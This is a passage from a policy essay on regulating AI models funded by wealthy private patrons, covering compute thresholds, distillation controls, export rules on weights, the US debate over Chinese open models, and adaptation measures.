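The change made the law simpler for companies that operate in both states. It also removed the only provision in either law based on how much developers spend, the natural way to cover a rich person with no customers. A proposed second New York act would require independent audits by state-licensed firms and might limit the computing resources AI companies use, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026).

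The table places some of the models described earlier on this scale. The figures for Puro-2B, Trinity Large, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K3 come from the earlier formula for pretraining compute, so they leave out post-training. The range for K3 assumes one to two times as much text as DeepSeek used.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Above 10^23 (EU, general-purpose)? | Above 10^25 (EU, systemic risk)? | Above 10^26 (California, New York)? |
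|---|---|---|---|---|
| nanochat | 4 × 10^19 | No | No | No |
| Puro-2B | 1.7 × 10^22 | No | No | No |
| EngGPT2 | 5.7 × 10^22 | No | No | No |
| Trinity Large | 1.3 × 10^24 | Yes | No | No |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | Yes | No | No |
| Kimi K3 | roughly 0.9 to 1.8 × 10^25 | Yes | Borderline | No |

If K3's true figure is anywhere near this range, a model that rivals the best American ones is far below the American threshold. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for GPT-5, about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, is also below it. A patron would struggle to reach the threshold even on purpose. An H100 peaks at about 990 trillion operations a second, so at 30% utilisation 10^26 FLOP takes about 94 million GPU-hours. That costs about $256 million at October's rental price and would take 10,000 chips 13 months.

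Thresholds this high put almost no burden on harmless research, though the lower European threshold adds a little. The Commission's guidelines cite eight small models, with 600 million to 3.8 billion parameters, whose training took between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, according to PPC Land, a trade news site. A university group could train a model in the upper part of that range and would then have some paperwork to do.

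### How a fixed threshold loses its reach

Better algorithms reduce the compute that a given capability needs, so a model of the same ability moves down this scale over time. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, a capability that takes 10^25 FLOP today will take this much after four years:

10^25 ÷ 3^4 = 10^25 ÷ 81 ≈ 1.2 × 10^23

That is about 1% of the systemic-risk threshold. A few months later the compute needed drops below 10^23, and the Act no longer treats the model as general-purpose. If the compute needed falls tenfold a year, the faster rate given earlier, this takes two years. The cost of matching GPT-3 fell at roughly the threefold rate. GPT-3 took at least $4.6 million of compute in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic offered the same performance for a tenth of that, although cheaper chips probably account for some of the saving.

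The price of reaching a given capability falls faster than the compute it requires, because chips also improve. If the price falls 4.23-fold a year, as in the earlier illustration, matching a run at the American threshold would cost about $0.8 million after four years, down from $256 million. A law that covers only a handful of companies today would by then miss thousands of people who could afford the same capability.

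The gap matters less for capabilities that somebody has already published, because matching them adds little risk. It is more worrying for abilities that only closed models have, such as the hacking skills that led Anthropic to restrict Mythos.

If legislators lowered the compute threshold every year to keep covering a fixed capability, the rule would apply to more and more small developers, and might one day apply to individual citizens. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) calls this impractical and undesirable. By 2024, 29 organisations had already trained 56 models with more compute than GPT-3. A rule that follows the frontier stays manageable because it covers only the leading developers, so it will never cover a patron who is years behind them.

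A law could instead apply to any model that does well on tests of dangerous skills. Someone would then have to test each model to find out whether the law covered it. Testing is a minor expense for a company, but for a student who fine-tuned a model for $5,000, it might cost more than the model did.

### Learning from somebody else's model

The thresholds fit badly when a patron starts from published weights. Under the Commission's guidelines, somebody who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. If nobody knows the original figure and the model poses a systemic risk, the line is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. One round of reasoning training on K3 would take an estimated 410,000 GPU-hours. Even if the chips never waited for data, that comes to:

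410,000 × 3,600 × 990 trillion ≈ 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP

A patron could therefore retrain K3 extensively, or remove its refusals, and stay well under the threshold. The rule makes sense for the many people who adapt models to a language or a trade, who would otherwise have to document a model they did not make. But it also exempts small changes intended to make a model more dangerous.

Companies do more than governments to control distillation from closed models. According to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026), the American government had no comprehensive policy on it by mid-October 2026. Anthropic had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models to suspected campaigns by Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. In October it stopped users from editing the record of a conversation in ways that draw out the model's reasoning. It also uses a detection system to look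 for bulk extraction, and can lower an account's limits, ban it or charge it for requests that return nothing usable. The company says these measures reduced the reasoning text that outsiders can extract by 90% to 99%.

Such measures slow the large followers. Researchers at DeepSeek estimated internally that their lag behind the best American models could grow from 3–6 months to 9 months if they lost this access completely. A patron needs much less data. The 100,000 worked answers in the earlier example are 0.05% of the traffic Anthropic flagged, and a patron can get them from an open model such as K3.1 Pro.

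Detecting distillation also burdens some honest users. Anthropic puts the false-positive rate of its detection system below 0.1%. If that rate applies to accounts, the system could wrongly flag up to 1,000 of every million legitimate customers. Researchers who study how models reason are probably over-represented among them, since their requests look most like distillation.

### Publishing, hosting and using the weights

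The United States does not require a licence to publish model weights. A January 2025 rule controlled exports of some closed models' weights but excluded published weights, as *The Open-Weight Paradox*, an essay on LessWrong, points out. The government stopped enforcing the rule that May, and the November 2026 chip rule formally removed the weight controls.

The US government has used export law against closed models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. *US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the government allowed a limited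 release of Mythos 5 about two weeks later. The department's letter could stop the models because they ran on their owner's machines, but it could not have stopped them if Anthropic had published the weights.

Developers would need a publishing licence before release, and this requirement would raise a constitutional problem. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it unclear whether weights count as speech, but argues that any licensing system should include free-speech protections either way. The government faced a similar difficulty when MIT Press printed Phil Zimmermann's encryption code. Just Security, an online law and security journal, objects on practical grounds that export controls on open models would force developers to check the identity of everyone who downloads one, ending open access while doing little about misuse at home.

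China may restrict the publication of model weights before America does. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that Xi Jinping's July speech called for both openness and "security and controllability", and thinks the government has not decided how to balance them. The government is reportedly considering export controls on the weights of its laboratories' most advanced models. Such controls would quickly affect patrons outside China, because many of the strongest models they can build on are Chinese.

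Hosting companies are the easiest to regulate after a release, at least for models as large as K3, which few users can run themselves. Stout argues that firms providing access are often in the best position to deal with misuse, and prefers regulating them over export controls. But regulating hosts doesn't reach small models, which people can run at home. Strict liability would also push hosts to drop obscure models they can't afford to check, including most of the models universities publish.

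Rules on use mostly concern what governments buy. A December 2025 defence bill gave the Pentagon 30 days to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems. Section 1651 of the Senate's proposed defence bill for 2027 would go further and exclude "derivative" models, meaning those fine-tuned, distilled or merged from listed Chinese models. It would exclude an American patron's version of Kimi even if the patron had removed everything the Pentagon objects to, though ordinary users could still run it.

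### The American argument over Chinese models

According to *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026), Moonshot published K3's weights on 27 July 2026, making it the largest open-weight model so far. According to *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026), the administration reportedly considered making American companies liable for hosting Chinese models and putting Moonshot on the Entity List, which would restrict what American firms can sell to it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table". Companies responded with the open letter described earlier.

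A reply to the letter in Tech Policy Press agreed that a ban would be a terrible idea but opposed exempting open models from the duty to reduce risk that closed ones should have. An article in Just Security warned that restricting American open models would send universities, start-ups and governments to Chinese ones. Sharma thinks a ban on downloads might be unlawful.

By mid-October the government had taken none of the steps it was considering. David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, suggested that companies' own defences against distillation reduced the need for government action. The China FIREWALL Act, a House bill introduced on 1 October, would bar federal agencies from buying Chinese models or software that relies on them. Neither that bill nor the Senate's section 1651 had become law by mid-October. The November rule restricted Chinese companies' access to chips but did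 not restrict their published models.

In the short run, a patron is close to the best possible position, because Kimi K3.1 Pro is legal to download, adapt and republish. But later Chinese models may arrive more slowly if their developers have less computing power, so the patron's starting point could fall further behind the best closed models.

Voluntary commitments cover even fewer developers. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The six do not include Amazon, which publishes Ergo, or any patron, Chinese company or nonprofit laboratory.

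The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would also reach patrons. According to a November article in Reason, a libertarian magazine, the bill would outlaw superintelligent systems and those with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced development. It has not become law. A ban based on what a system can do would apply to a billionaire and a company alike, but it would get harder to enforce each year as forbidden capabilities became cheaper to develop. Pilz and colleagues similarly argue that pauses work while few developers have a capability, but later need global coordination and strict oversight of compute, which may still not be enough.

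### Duties on the developers who get there first

Pilz and colleagues would put the main legal burden on the largest spenders. Dangerous abilities such as hacking probably require high performance, so they should appear first in models from the companies that spend the most. Governments can require those companies to test for such abilities and report the results, which gives officials time to prepare before the abilities spread more widely.

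That warning may last years if a patron trains from scratch, but only months if the patron starts from published weights. Even a good warning helps only if defence is possible. Pilz and colleagues name some conditions, including that the defenders' models are far enough ahead of the ones that have spread and that the law permits the defence. For instance, a program that repairs networks automatically needs permission to access those networks.

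This measure fits the second view, that the largest spenders keep the lead, because it depends on their reaching new abilities first. It also helps people who fear a single reckless release, because they learn which dangers to expect. Its main weakness is that it does not restrict the patron. A small model that a patron trained on hazardous biology might also be dangerous without a large company ever having tested it. Pilz and colleagues can reply that most general abilities appear first in the largest spenders' models, and that a careful patron could learn from the same reports what to test for. They also want developers to give weights only to responsible researchers until a risk is clear, which patrons could do too.

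### Preparing for models that nobody can stop

Bernardi and colleagues assume that capable models will spread, and ask how society can reduce the damage. They split the path to harm into five steps: someone develops a capability, others gain access to it, someone uses it harmfully, that use causes an initial harm, and further damage follows. Rules on chips, training and weights act on the first two steps. Adaptation acts on the last three, through what they call avoidance, defence and remedy.

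One of their examples is a criminal who uses a model to write convincing emails that trick an arms manufacturer's staff into giving up passwords. The company can make it harder to find its employees' contact details (avoidance), train them to spot such emails and limit who can open sensitive files (defence), and plant false documents so that a thief can't trust what was stolen (remedy). None of this depends on who trained the model. If each measure halved the chance or size of the harm at its step, the expected damage would fall to an eighth:

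½ × ½ × ½ = ⅛

For biological weapons, Pilz and colleagues suggest controls on laboratory equipment and checks on orders for synthetic DNA, which would hinder an attacker even if the knowledge were freely available. These measures burden honest biologists somewhat, but they don't restrict AI research.

Adaptation serves both the first and third views, which few other measures do. It protects people from a reckless release and weakens the case for restricting careful ones. One objection is that some harms, such as a new disease, move too fast for society to adapt. The public also pays for the defences, while the patron who made them necessary pays nothing. Bernardi and colleagues present adaptation as a complement to controls. It is the only approach here that still works when the patron is anonymous, foreign or already finished. They cite an estimate that 27% of spending on climate change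 goes to adapting to it. That share may be a starting point for discussion, though nobody knows the right one for AI.

### Public compute and patrons' own conditions

Shared public compute would mainly serve the first view, by letting people outside the large companies train models without a wealthy patron. For the $240 million a year given earlier, a public cluster of 10,000 H100s could supply about 88 million GPU-hours, roughly 30 times what DeepSeek-V3's final training run used. That is enough for one strong open model and the experiments behind it, or for hundreds of small projects. The operators could require safety tests before release, which a government can't easily require of a patron who owns the chips.

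The drawbacks are that the operators become gatekeepers themselves and that the leading companies can use whatever the researchers publish. Neither seems decisive. Applicants whom a committee turns down can still look for a private patron, as the pill's researchers did, and publishing anything makes it available to large companies too. Sharma also wants America to offer other countries open models with affordable compute, but admits that almost nobody is doing so.

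Patrons can also set their own conditions, and they have leverage because they pay before the model exists. A grant agreement can require the laboratory to publish its data and methods, which OpenAI's early donors could have asked for. It can require the team to filter dangerous material from the pretraining data, compare the finished model with the best open ones before release, and give software maintainers early access. It can also give the final decision on release to a few named people instead of the patron.

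Licences can impose some conditions after a model is released. K3's licence requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement with Moonshot, and a patron could use a similar clause to make hosts check their customers. This would constrain established companies, which have something to lose, but not a user who downloads the weights anonymously.

Such conditions address the third view without requiring anything of people a law can't reach. The objection is that the careless patron, whose decision matters most, will adopt none of them. The earlier arithmetic of the unilateralist's curse gives a partial answer. With five patrons who are each wrong 5% of the time, the chance of a bad release falls from 23% to about 5% if four of them each leave the decision to an independent five-person panel that votes by majority. Nearly all the remaining risk comes from the patron who refused.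 If that patron has a 50% chance of misjudging the model, the total risk is at least 50% whatever the others do.
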